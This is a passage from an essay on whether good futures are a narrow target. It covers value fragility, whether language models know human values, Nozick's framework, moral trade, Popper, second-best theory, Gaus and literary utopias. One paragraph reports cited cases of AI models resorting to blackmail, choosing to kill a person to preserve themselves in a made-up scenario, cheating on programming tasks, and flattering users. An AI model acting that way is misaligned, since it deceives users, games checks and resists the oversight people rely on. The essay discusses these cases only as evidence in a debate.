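Grace's defenders answered that face generators produce likely faces rather than searching for the highest-scoring one. One well-known generator makes a normal face at its most probable setting. But the most probable result isn't always good. A critic noted that the most probable essay, after adjusting for length, is one word repeated over and over. Some planning systems let users choose how strongly to favor high-scoring plans, and favoring them more strongly gives plans that score better but are less realistic. Keeping an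 AI close to what is typical would be safer, but it might rule out good futures that look nothing like the past.

Grace doubts that powerful AI will push its goals to an extreme. Perfect maximising takes more computation than any physical system can do, and if near-perfect maximisers tend to wreck things, customers will want something milder. An AI could plan strategically to raise Walmart's profits without trying to reorganise the universe around them. Her optimism about slightly wrong values depends heavily on this doubt, because a small error does far more damage in a system that pushes its goals to an extreme.

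### Fragile to what?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, reviewed Grace's essay and thought that the two sides were debating different claims. He treats fragility as how much worse outcomes get when something disturbs the goals of those who shape the future, given how events then unfold. The same slightly wrong goal might be ruinous in a single all-powerful maximiser and fairly harmless in one of many systems that people keep adjusting. Two people who agree completely about what is valuable can therefore disagree about whether value is fragile, because one expects the maximiser and the other expects the many systems.

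Turner did defend the weaker claim that something has to steer the future towards what people value, because no set of choices can serve every goal at once. In a standard mathematical model of decisions, an agent with no idea which goal is correct cannot guarantee more than half of the available value. The stronger claim that an unsteered future would contain almost nothing of worth needs a further argument. The simplest is that a good world for people needs resources that most other goals would use differently.

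John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, preferred to leave the course of events out of the definition and ask how we measure the distance between two sets of values. Two descriptions of a good future might seem almost the same to a person but be far apart in a machine's representation of the world. Value could then be fragile by the machine's measure even though it is robust by the human one.

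Wentworth sketched a toy model of this. Near the best state of the world, the loss from a small change is about half the curvature of value in that direction, multiplied by the square of the change. If the best state is worth 1, and the curvature is 0.02 for architecture and 200 for freedom, then a change of 0.1 in architecture reduces value by 0.0001, while the same change in freedom reduces it by 1, to zero. If we instead measure freedom on a scale a hundred times finer, the old 0.1 becomes 10, the curvature for freedom falls to 0.02, and a change of 0.1 reduces value by only 0.0001. The new scale makes value look robust instead of fragile, although neither the world nor anyone's values have changed.

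Which changes can actually happen does not depend on the scale. If only architecture can vary much, every reachable future is nearly ideal, but if freedom can easily fall by 0.1 on the old scale, few are. Wentworth said the model had a long list of problems, but it shows why we can't tell whether "value is fragile" until somebody says how large the errors are and where they fall. The product model of the future's value has the same gap, because its results depend on the range of scores it assumes.

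### What language models know about human values

By 2023, chatbots could discuss moral dilemmas sensibly. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that this should make Yudkowsky and Soares more optimistic. Yudkowsky had imagined a genie that throws someone's mother out of a burning building when they wish for her to be out of it. Soares had compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room after Mickey Mouse tells it to fill a cauldron. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, usually did what people meant. Anyone could also ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's.

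Barnett thought that specifying what people value in a form a machine can use had turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares expected. He said that making a machine care about those values was a separate problem and remained unsolved.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the difficulty had always been shaping what it wants, and that the complexity of human values makes this harder because there is more to get into its preferences. Another critic said that a machine could just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and that nobody thinks this helps much with alignment.

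A later commenter noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the values people state when asked, while Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to what people would want after long, idealised reflection. GPT-4 could report what people say, but nobody knows what they would conclude after such reflection. If everyday values are good enough to guide the future, the target is fairly broad and machines can already describe it. If only the idealised values will do, Barnett's evidence doesn't show how broad the target is.

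Later studies have tested the gap between knowing values and acting on them. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts about work, money, study, relationships and everyday ethics. Each dilemma offered four actions, each expressing a different one of ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. The researchers counted how often models and people chose each value. The models' average rates had a correlation of 0.99 with those of 47 American volunteers, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence for Barnett's first claim, but it compares only ten averages, which can agree closely even when individual decisions differ. Two of the tested models had also written the possible actions.

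Huang and colleagues also used a standard values questionnaire, and the correlation between the answers and the choices was only 0.32 for the models. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which covers 14,784 actions, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the value of social power in a scenario about health in Nigeria, then selected an action that expressed it. So a model's stated values poorly predict its choices, as Yudkowsky's side would expect. But the correlation was only 0.41 for the human volunteers, so the inconsistency is not evidence of an alien mind.

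Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on cases of bad behaviour. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to kill a person to preserve themselves in a made-up scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on programming tasks, and ChatGPT starting to flatter users after an update. They consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly.

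Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that these vices are human rather than alien, and that they are rare. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The three run Mechanize, which works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a stake in the answer. Their reply weakens the claim that AI systems have alien motives, but it is less reassuring about the future, because people with ordinary human vices have run some terrible societies. A fault that rarely shows in conversation could also matter a great deal in a system that controlled an army.

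The same research gives a reason to distrust any single description of human values. Among Huang and colleagues' volunteers, the correlation between two people's values ranged from −0.79, which is close to opposite, to 0.98, while the choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. A future built to suit the average person might suit many people badly.

### Nozick's framework for utopia

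The philosopher Robert Nozick based a theory of utopia on the differences between people. In Part III of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he lists a few dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and the reader's parents, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks not, and concludes that utopia is a framework in which people can try out many utopias. People may voluntarily join together to live by their idea of a good life, but they may not impose it on anyone else.

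Nozick reaches this view through a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like and live in it, but the people you create can leave for worlds they create themselves. If you make yourself a pampered king, your subjects will leave. A world is *stable* if none of its inhabitants can imagine another world that they would rather live in and that would last even though everyone was free to leave it. In a stable world, nobody can demand more from the others than they contribute, because the others would do better without them, and nobody has to accept less than they contribute, because another group would offer them more.

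Nozick adds that good things conflict, so no society can have all of them in full, and that people are too complex for anyone to design the right society in advance. He thinks it is better to let people start many communities and see which ones they choose to stay in. Braga Weber (2025) notes that he also speaks favourably of learning from the successes and failures of past social experiments.

Nozick, a libertarian, argues that the real-world version of this framework is a minimal state, which does little more than protect people against force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. The communities inside it need not be libertarian. They can share all their property, ban luxuries or regulate their members' private lives, as long as the members agreed to join. The framework therefore makes the good disjunctive in one important way, since no single kind of community has to suit everyone.

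### The conditions that the framework adds

The framework itself has to meet several conditions at once. Most obviously, people must be able to leave their communities. In the thought experiment, leaving is free and there is always somewhere to go, but in real life people need money, information and another community that will take them. Nozick recognised that some communities might keep their members ignorant of the alternatives, and that someone would then have to protect the freedom to move.

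Communities also have to live at peace with each other. Real communities, unlike imaginary worlds, can invade their neighbours or pollute their rivers. Nozick has a central authority settle disputes between communities and stop strong ones from seizing weak ones. That authority needs enough power to restrain the strongest community without becoming a danger itself.

Children are an even harder case, because they never agreed to join. Nozick says they must somehow learn about the other ways of life open to them, and he recognizes that their community may see this knowledge as a threat. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The ruling helped an unusual community survive, but it also made it harder for the community's children to live anywhere else.

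The freedom to leave does little for those whom no community wants. If groups compete for members who contribute at least as much as they take, every group may reject a severely disabled person. Farm animals can't leave at all, and the same could be true of conscious software if people ever create it. All of them need protection beyond the freedom to leave, which adds at least one more condition to the list.

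The extra conditions may still be worth accepting. Suppose that any one plan for a society has a 20% chance of turning out well. If the framework needs four independent conditions, and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. If ten communities then try independent plans, the chance that at least one turns out well is about 89%, which makes the overall chance about 59%. One good community gives people somewhere better to go and something to copy, though it doesn't make a whole civilisation good. The numbers are invented, and the result would be much worse if the ten plans shared the same flaw.

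Nozick admits that the framework can't satisfy people who want everyone to live in one way whether they like it or not. Its test of a society is also whether its members would choose to stay, and on a linear view a society could pass that test and still miss nearly all the value available.

### Trade between moral views

People with different values might be able to reach even a narrow target by bargaining. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought considers this more likely than everyone agreeing. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. But as technology lets people pursue their final goals more exactly, a life designed for the most pleasure and a life designed to satisfy the most preferences will grow less alike.

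People can benefit from trade even if they disagree about what is good. A multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait could buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because the other owners care less about them. Similarly, if most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get almost everything they want. If some people value bliss and others value wisdom, they could together create beings who have both. Through such trades, people with the correct moral view might get a mostly-great future even if they are a small minority, perhaps as few as one in a million.

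Bargaining achieves much less when both sides hold linear views and want as many resources as possible for different purposes. Two believers who worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Each side then gets roughly what its own resources can produce, so the outcome depends heavily on the share of resources that people with the correct view start with. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in a thousand has altruistic preferences, altruists would make up about one in a hundred people with linear preferences.

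Threats are a more serious weakness. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never existed. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if no threat were carried out. The table shows when Forethought thinks trade would lead to a mostly-great future.

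| Correct moral view | People carry out some threats | Institutions prevent threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a ceiling, bads are subtracted from goods before it applies, and bads don't weigh much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bads weigh much more than goods | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a ceiling, which applies to goods and bads separately | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has no ceiling | Unlikely, unless other common views happen to be compatible | Unlikely, with the same exception |

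A law against threats would help, but Forethought isn't sure that rival groups would all accept such a law or that it would last. Trade also depends on power being widely spread, since a small ruling group may include nobody with the correct view. Majority rule could also cause problems if it let most people ban something they cared little about but a minority valued highly.

Like Nozick's framework, moral trade requires people to agree on rules rather than on what is good, and the rules may be hard to secure. MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments about convergence and trade first raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after closer analysis he settled on 5% to 10%.

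## The view that no blueprint can work and that correcting errors matters most

Both sides so far compare a future with the best one people could reach, and they disagree about how many futures come close. A third group of writers thinks this comparison is a mistake. Some deny that a best society is a coherent idea. Others think nobody knows enough to plan one, so a society does better to find and repair its worst faults.

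### Goods that conflict

Isaiah Berlin (1909–97), a British philosopher and historian of ideas, made the first kind of objection. According to Reason's *Conflict of Visions*, he thought Western political thought generally rests on three assumptions: that every moral question has one true answer, that people can in principle discover it, and that all these answers are compatible. His best-known argument is against the third. In a passage that Schneiderman (2014) quotes, Berlin points out that complete liberty would leave wolves free to eat sheep, while perfect equality would require holding back the ablest people. Justice also conflicts with mercy, and spontaneity with careful planning. In his essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he concludes that a society with every good thing in full is "conceptually incoherent" as well as out of reach.

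If Berlin is right, a list that asks for the maximum of every good is impossible for any society to satisfy, not just hard to satisfy, as conjunctive writers think. But Moorhouse and MacAskill measure futures against the best *feasible* one, which includes whatever compromises people can't avoid. Their question is how many other compromises are nearly as good.

A small model in the political theorist David Wiens's *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (2019) helps to answer this, though he built it for another purpose. Wiens scores an imaginary society from 0 to 1 on freedom, equality and security, and multiplies the three scores to get its value. The goods compete, because the most freedom a society can have is 1 minus the square of the product of equality and security. A completely free society therefore scores zero on at least one of the other two. The best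 society scores about 0.67 on freedom and, for example, 0.76 each on equality and security.

Nobody in this imaginary world can have everything, as Berlin says, but good compromises are common. Any level of freedom between about 0.48 and 0.82 allows at least 90% of the best feasible value, and any level between 0.22 and 0.96 allows at least half. Nearly three-quarters of the possible levels are therefore compatible with a mostly-great society, even though the model multiplies its scores, the rule that made the target look narrow before.

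The result depends on the shape of the trade-off. In Wiens's model, a society near either extreme can gain a lot of one good by giving up a little of another. But Wiens also quotes Amartya Sen's example of a drinker who prefers red wine to white but would rather have either than a mixture. If societies are like that, a halfway point between a contemplative society and a commercial one could be worse than both. Good societies would then be far apart, but there would still be more than one. We can't tell which case we are in just from the fact that goods conflict.

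Berlin might reject the exercise, because he thought that any choice between great goods could bring a loss that nothing makes up for. This raises Byrnes's doubt about whether the goodness of a future can be measured on a scale at all. Philosophy Break describes the modest society Berlin hoped for as a basically decent one, in which no party can seize total power and force its utopia on everyone else.

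### Popper's case for small repairs

The philosopher of science Karl Popper (1902–1994) objected to blueprints because of what planners cannot know. He gave his reasons in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, which leontrolski (2022) reprints for programmers in *Karl Popper on rewrites*.

Utopian planners argue that rational action needs an aim, so rational politics must start with a picture of the ideal state. Popper calls this approach *utopian engineering* and finds the argument for it attractive and therefore dangerous. His alternative, *piecemeal engineering*, is to look for a society's most urgent evils and fight them, changing one institution at a time.

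His main argument is that planners who try to rebuild a whole society will struggle to find out when they are wrong. Rebuilding takes concentrated power and disrupts many people's lives for years, so the planners have to ignore many complaints. But complaints are how they would learn that a measure was doing harm, and silencing the unreasonable ones also silences the reasonable ones. The work will also outlast the planners. Successors who have lived through the upheaval may want a different ideal, and the steps already taken may lead away from it.

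Large changes are also hard to learn from. If a government reforms taxes, schools and land ownership in the same year and people become poorer, nobody can tell which reform was to blame. If it reforms only one, it can see the effects more clearly and undo the change. Popper grants that engineers design entire factories from blueprints, but he argues that they can do this only because earlier engineers made many small mistakes on earlier machines, and that nobody has that kind of experience with whole societies.

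Popper thought people can agree on evils more easily than on ideals, because those who suffer can judge for themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* connects this with his "negative utilitarianism", the view that politics should aim mainly to reduce suffering rather than increase happiness. He also held that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain.

This doesn't imply that good societies are rare or that ideals can't be achieved. Popper points out that people have achieved things once declared impossible, such as institutions that keep the peace within a state. His piecemeal reformer may even have a blueprint in mind. Someone could accept Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that the target is narrow and still agree with Popper that nobody should plan a route straight to it.

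Popper's method works best when victims can complain and mistakes are reversible. Farm animals and people not yet born can't complain, so a piecemeal reformer could easily miss the flaws that Moorhouse and MacAskill fear in a contented society. A nuclear war would leave little chance to try again. It is also unclear which reforms count as piecemeal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he was writing his main political books.

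In the lecture, Popper agreed with the utopians that a socialist experiment in an isolated village would teach little, because it would not show how socialism works under normal social conditions. He also thought such a village repeats the planner's mistake on a small scale by changing everything at once. By his standards, we would learn more from an intentional community that changed one rule and kept the rest.

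### When one condition fails

Changing one thing at a time has its own difficulty, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described in 1956 in their *theory of the second best*. Economic theory lists conditions for an efficient economy, one in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when one of these conditions cannot be met, meeting more of the others may not help and can do harm.

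Lipsey (2007), in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, goes back over one of their examples. A small country makes one good, say bread, and imports two others. Without any tariffs, people would buy the right amounts of all three. But suppose the country has a tariff on one of the imports, cars, which it can't remove. People now buy too few cars and too much bread. The best tariff on the second import depends on what that import is:

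- If people use it with cars, as they do petrol, the government should subsidise it, because cheap petrol encourages them to buy cars.
- If they use it with bread, as they do butter, its tariff should be higher than the one on cars, because this discourages them from buying bread.
- If it is a substitute for both bread and cars, its tariff should be somewhere between zero and the tariff on cars.

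The ideal is no tariffs in all three cases, so knowing the ideal doesn't help the government choose. Wiens quotes a simpler example from the philosopher Robert Goodin. A buyer wants a new silver Rolls-Royce, but the dealer has none. A new silver Ford has two of the three features the buyer wanted, yet the buyer may prefer a year-old black Mercedes, which has none of them.

A society that meets nine of ten conditions for a good future could therefore be worse than one that meets five. But the theorem is about which of the remaining options is best, not about how much value is lost when a condition fails. In Wiens's model, if something tilts the balance between freedom and security too far towards freedom, the best the society can do is to have 0.8 of freedom, with a lower combined level of equality and security. It should also give up the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even though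 it could keep it. This second-best society still has about 93% of the value of the ideal one.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks people read too much into the theorem of second best. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, he points out that it concerns the ratios between goods. If each basic good adds separately to the total, and more of it is always better, then the best society we can reach is also the closest to the ideal. This seems right, but "closest" here means little more than having the highest total, so the result doesn't help a reformer who doesn't already know how much each good contributes.

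Lipsey's practical advice is close to Popper's. He thinks there are few, if any, general rules for improving an economy one step at a time. But he thinks advisers can still compare two farm programmes or find the cheapest way to cut a pollutant. To do so, they have to study what a change would do in that case, including its effects elsewhere, and use their judgement.

### Stuck on a small hill

In *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), the political philosopher Gerald Gaus applied a similar idea to whole societies, using a model that the biologist Stuart Kauffman had developed to study how genes interact. The model can be pictured as a map on which each point is a possible society, similar societies are side by side, and height represents justice. If each institution contributes to justice independently of the others, the map has a single smooth hill, and every improvement leads towards the top.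 If the value of one institution depends on the others, the map may be *rugged*, with many peaks. A society on a *local peak* is more just than all its neighbours, but there may be a much more just one elsewhere on the map.

Ten yes-or-no institutions give 1,024 possible societies. A society is a peak if it scores higher than all ten societies that differ from it in one institution. If the institutions don't interact, there is only one peak. If they interact so much that a society's score is unrelated to the scores of those ten, each society has a one in eleven chance of being a peak, so there are about 93 peaks.

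A simple example with three institutions shows the problem. Suppose a country has no elections, free press or independent courts, and its people live fairly quietly. The scores below are invented.

| Institutions the country has | Value |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 50 |
| Elections only | 35 |
| Free press only | 45 |
| Independent courts only | 40 |
| Elections and free press | 40 |
| Elections and independent courts | 45 |
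| Free press and independent courts | 60 |
| All three | 90 |

Elections alone make things worse, because the ruler's friends count the votes and the losers take to the streets. A free press alone exposes crimes that no judge will punish, and independent courts alone give power to judges whom nobody watches. All three together would raise the value from 50 to 90, but a reformer who tries one change at a time, and reverses any that does harm, will never get above 50.

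This is the strongest objection to Popper's method, but in this example a slightly bolder reformer can still make progress. Freeing the press and the courts together raises the value to 60, and adding elections then raises it to 90. A reformer who accepts a temporary loss of 5 could even make all the changes one at a time, starting with the press. Neither plan involves rebuilding the whole society. But it is hard to know which changes to combine, since ten institutions form 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three.

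In a reply to critics, Gaus (2018) imagines a country that can run each of four areas (public goods, private goods, incomes and jobs) by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, which makes 81 possible societies. At present, a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets do everything else, which scores 50. For a certain kind of socialist, the ideal society scores 100. It keeps the market for private goods and runs the other three areas by democratic vote.

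Letting people vote on public goods would bring the country closer to this ideal, but it might lower the score to 40, because the market would still set incomes and the rich could sway the vote. Putting a bureaucracy in charge of incomes might raise the score to 60. Gaus treats this second change as a step away from the ideal, because it would give an expert elite great power over the economy. If we just count institutions, however, the change moves the country neither closer to the ideal nor farther from it. Distance from an ideal therefore depends partly on how people decide which societies are alike.

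Gaus calls this conflict between improving a society now and moving it towards the ideal "The Choice". He thinks it is almost certain to arise when many institutions interact. People can predict fairly well how a society much like their own would work, but the ideal is usually very different from what they know. Anyone who turns down the 60 is giving up a fairly safe gain for a guess. They will probably also change their minds about the ideal as they get closer to it. Holbo (2016), in *More On Gaus’ The Tyranny of the Ideal*, reads Gaus as advising that we should probably climb whatever mountain we are already on.

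The advice is less discouraging if people disagree about which societies are alike. A change that seems large to one person may seem small to another, so a varied group is less likely to get stuck. Gaus accepts this only in part, because people find it hard to judge a society that seems remote to them, even if somebody else finds it familiar. Nozick's framework, in which many communities try different rules, would give people some direct experience of such societies.

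No one knows how rugged the real map is. Gaus cites the fieldwork of Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who found that the rules within real institutions depend strongly on one another and on local conditions. This is good evidence for some ruggedness, but it doesn't show how many peaks there are or how much their heights differ.

A very rugged map can still have many good societies on it. Suppose that each of ten institutions adds 10 points regardless of the others. Then only 11 of the 1,024 possible societies score at least 90, namely the one with all ten institutions and the ten that lack just one. If each society's score is instead random between 0 and 100, about 100 societies score at least 90. The rugged map has about nine times as many good societies, but nothing shows a reformer where they are.

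### Ideals that nobody will reach

The philosopher David Estlund thinks critics dismiss ideals too quickly. In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) describes Messy Bill, who is too lazy to take his rubbish to the kerb. Bill won't do it, but he could, and he still ought to. Similarly, a standard of justice isn't mistaken just because people will never live up to it.

Another of his examples has the same structure as the country with no elections, press or courts. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches up the wound. Neither will do her part, whatever the other does. Slice is right not to cut because Patch won't stitch, and Patch has nothing to stitch because Slice won't cut. Together they could have saved the patient, but neither could help by acting alone. If we looked only for single changes that would help, we would find none and might conclude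 that nothing was wrong.

Estlund rejects the assumption that meeting more of an ideal's conditions must help, which he calls the "fallacy of approximation". He thinks an ideal can still help people see what their society lacks and find something to make up for it, even if that takes them further from the ideal. For example, suppose ideal courts have two equally good lawyers argue a case while the judge mostly listens. If poor defendants have no lawyer, a silent judge makes things easier for the prosecution. A judge who asks questions on the defendant's behalf departs further from the ideal but restores some of the missing fairness.

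In a 2025 book, Wiens denies that models of ideal societies can show us what to aim for, though he thinks they can help us interpret our concepts. The court example is weak support for Estlund, since reformers could know why defendants need lawyers without a picture of a perfectly just society. Reformers may still find an ideal for a single institution useful, even if they can't use one for a whole society.

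### Viatopia

MacAskill accepts much of the case against blueprints. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he writes that many past utopias look dystopian now, and he expects our descendants to find ours abhorrent. But he doesn't think it is enough to fix the most urgent problems one by one. He expects AI far more capable than any human to cause many huge problems at once, and people will need a way to set priorities, for instance when deciding whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain time for wisdom and security.

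He proposes aiming instead for viatopia, an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares humanity to lost travellers who climb to higher ground to look around, which helps only if they can see farther from there. In Gaus's model, people whose society is better than any similar one still know little about very different societies, so a viatopia has to be good at learning about unfamiliar ways of living as well as being safe and rich.

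MacAskill gives a provisional list of what a viatopia might need. Some items would help a society whatever its goals:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

The others would help it to choose good goals and reach them:

- keeping a wide range of futures possible
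- people who are able and willing to reflect on their values
- public debate in which better arguments win over time
- ways of making decisions that help people get what they value
- enough stability to protect all of this

MacAskill doesn't say that a viatopia needs all ten of these items. If it did, they would form another conjunction, and with an independent 90% chance of each, the chance of getting there would be about 35%. Missing one of the items also matters less than missing an ultimate good would, because most of them are means to an end. One can sometimes make up for another, and a society that has some of them can use those to acquire the rest.

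Suppose a society good at correcting errors has an 80% chance of repairing any failed condition before the damage becomes permanent. Each condition's chance of holding then rises from 90% to 98%, and the chance that all ten hold rises from 35% to about 82%. The ability to correct errors is itself a condition, and if there is only a 90% chance of having it, the overall figure is about 77%. So viatopia moves the conjunction to the conditions for good steering, but it could also make the conjunction much easier to satisfy. How much easier depends on whether the failures can be repaired, and a few, such as a catastrophe that kills everyone, cannot.

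It is also hard to tell whether a society is on track without knowing where it should end up. MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but a society with mistaken values may misjudge which arguments are better. If Berlin is right, good arguments might not lead to one conclusion, because several ways of balancing the great goods could be equally defensible.

In a reply to MacAskill, charbel raphael suggests combining all three approaches: local experiments with different visions of a good society, a budget for solving urgent problems, and viatopia as a shared aim. The shared aim is the hard part, charbel raphael concedes, because common values usually come from history rather than design.

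The items on MacAskill's list can also conflict. He wants a society to keep its options open, but he also wants its institutions to be stable enough that nobody, including a dictator, can easily overturn them. Too much stability could lead to *lock-in*, a state in which nobody can change a society's values or institutions any more, even to correct what its founders got wrong.

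## Does the difficulty of describing a utopia show that good futures are rare?

MacAskill's viatopia leaves the best society undescribed, partly because older descriptions have aged badly. Writers have published utopias since Thomas More's in 1516, and few readers today would choose to live in any of them. This doesn't show that good societies are rare, because a description can fail to convince for reasons unrelated to how many societies would be good to live in.

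Suppose a written utopia has a 95% chance of failing to appeal to readers if good futures are rare, and a 90% chance if they are common. Someone who starts out undecided should then move from 50% to about 51% confidence that good futures are rare after reading one that fails. Many failed utopias would be much stronger evidence, but only if they failed independently, and they may all have failed for the same reason.

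### A week at Chautauqua

In the 1890s the American psychologist and philosopher William James visited Chautauqua, a lakeside resort in New York State where families went for lectures and concerts. He planned to stay a day but stayed a week. The resort had a college, model schools, sports of every kind, a chorus of seven hundred and constantly running soda fountains. It had no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James called it a foretaste of what society might be without suffering. Yet when he left, he caught himself sighing with relief and longing for something "primordial and savage" to restore the balance.

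At first, William James thought Chautauqua lacked danger because good had won so completely there that nobody had anything left to fight. He changed his mind on the train to Buffalo, when he saw a workman high up on the iron frame of a building. In *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), he criticizes himself for judging life "with the eyes of a remote spectator". He had looked for heroism in battles and romances and missed it in ordinary work. Even at Chautauqua, he decided, people surely had inner struggles that a visitor couldn't see.

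James ends with a conjunctive account of a significant life. Such a life needs both an ideal and the virtues of courage and effort. He calls its significance "some sort of a product" of inner virtue and outer place. But he thinks this combination can occur almost anywhere, among labourers and professors alike, and that no change in outward conditions will end the chance of it. His view shows how a good life can need several things at once and still be common.

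William James's recoil from Chautauqua is weak evidence against the place, since he was happy while he was there and disliked it only afterwards. In a companion essay, *On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings*, he argues that people are bad at judging what makes other people's lives matter. In *Beware the Too-Perfect Life*, a later visitor describes a sudden urge to pack and run, but admits that thousands of people go back every year. They go for a holiday, though, so their return doesn't show whether they would want to stay for good.

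### Happiness as relief

George Orwell argues in *Can Socialists Be Happy?* (1943), which he published in *Tribune* under the name John Freeman, that utopias are hard to describe because people can describe happiness only by contrast. The Cratchits in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol* seem happy because for once they have enough to eat. If they had a goose every day, the scene would lose its charm.

Orwell applies this to H. G. Wells, whose imaginary worlds have no war, poverty, disease or overwork. He says everyone wants to be rid of those things, but hardly anyone wants to live in such a world. Swift could make human vice vivid, but the wise horses he admired in *Gulliver's Travels* lead such uneventful lives that they seem almost glad to die. Preachers can terrify a congregation with hell, but they resort to words like "bliss" to describe heaven. Orwell compares most inventors of utopias to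 a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

This explains more about writing than about living. Relief needs an earlier pain, but friendship and absorbing work don't obviously need one. A reader may need to see the pawnshop in the background even if the people at the table don't. Orwell himself hesitates between the two claims when he says that people can't describe happiness, "nor perhaps" imagine it, except by contrast. If people could *feel* happiness only by contrast, lasting happiness would be impossible and good futures would be very rare, but his literary examples can't show that feeling it depends on contrast.

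Orwell thought socialists' real aim was human brotherhood, and that they could work towards it without a detailed picture. He wrote that a world at war wanted peace, although it had no experience of peace and could not define it accurately. But *Orwell Reconsidered* (1960) points out that in his essay on Arthur Koestler, he said any rational political decision first requires "a picture of the future". It replies that people need some picture, but a much less detailed one than Orwell wanted, which is close to what he had said in *Tribune*.

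### The limits of what people can imagine

In *Progress Versus Utopia; or, Can We Imagine the Future?* (1982), the Marxist literary critic Fredric Jameson argues that utopian books are useful because they fail. He thinks their deepest purpose is to make readers notice that they cannot imagine utopia. Someone who has always lived among people working for wages can easily picture shorter hours or better pay, but may have much more trouble picturing what people would do all day, and how they would earn each other's respect, if nobody needed a wage. Noticing what they can't picture teaches them something about their own society.

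In a later essay, published in Danish as *Utopiens politik*, Jameson attributes the failure to the "ideological closure of the system" rather than to the writers. He means that a social order limits the alternatives its members can think of. A review of his work in the *London Review of Books* contrasts this with the usual literary utopia, where the inhabitants talk for hours about their faultless underfloor heating.

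If Jameson is right, people in different societies should fail at describing a utopia in different ways. Orwell's remark that overworked peasants pictured heaven as endless rest gives this some support. But on Jameson's theory every attempt would fail whether there was one good society or a million, so the failures can't show how many there are.

Some utopias have also inspired their readers. Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) describes a Boston of the year 2000 in which the state runs industry and everyone has an equal income. Admirers founded clubs to promote its ideas, and some 200 utopian books appeared between 1887 and 1895, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Why utopias still matter*. William Morris disliked Bellamy's vision so much that he answered it with *News from Nowhere* (1890), about a rural England of craftsmen. Jameson's *Archaeologies of the Future* treats the two books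 as sides in a public debate.

Utopias persuaded many people in the 1890s and few fifty years later, although the range of possible good societies had not changed. The rarity of good societies therefore doesn't easily explain why utopias are unconvincing. The change more likely came from what people had lived through in between, including two world wars and several dictatorships that promised paradise. Readers' reactions depend heavily on when they are reading, and Bellamy's popularity doesn't show that his Boston would have been a good place to live.

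### Utopias with faults

In the 1970s several novelists stopped trying to describe perfect societies. In *Demand the Impossible* (1986), the literary scholar Tom Moylan called their books *critical utopias*. These books treat utopia as a hope rather than a blueprint, and they show the faults and quarrels of the better society as well as those of the world it left behind.

Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed* (1974) is one of Moylan's main examples. About 170 years before the story begins, anarchists left the rich planet Urras and settled its dry moon, Anarres. They have no government, money or private property, and they share everything, including the hardship of famine. Nobody can give the physicist Shevek an order, but he struggles to publish his best work because an older colleague controls access to the presses and wants his own name on it. A friend of his writes an unconventional play,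 suffers for it and ends up in an asylum. Another friend argues that public opinion has become a government that nobody admits to having. Shevek travels to Urras, where he first sees luxury and later sees soldiers fire on protesters. He goes home still believing in Anarres and hoping to change it.

Anarres would score badly for comfort and only moderately for freedom of thought, so multiplying its scores on each good, as in the product model, would give a low result. Many readers nevertheless find it more attractive than the flawless societies that Orwell complained about, partly because a novel needs trouble, and partly because Shevek and his friends can see what is going wrong and set up their own press to fight it. Their society could still correct itself, which is what Popper and MacAskill care about most. But admiring a novel is different from wanting to live in it, and few readers would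 choose to live through the famine on Anarres.

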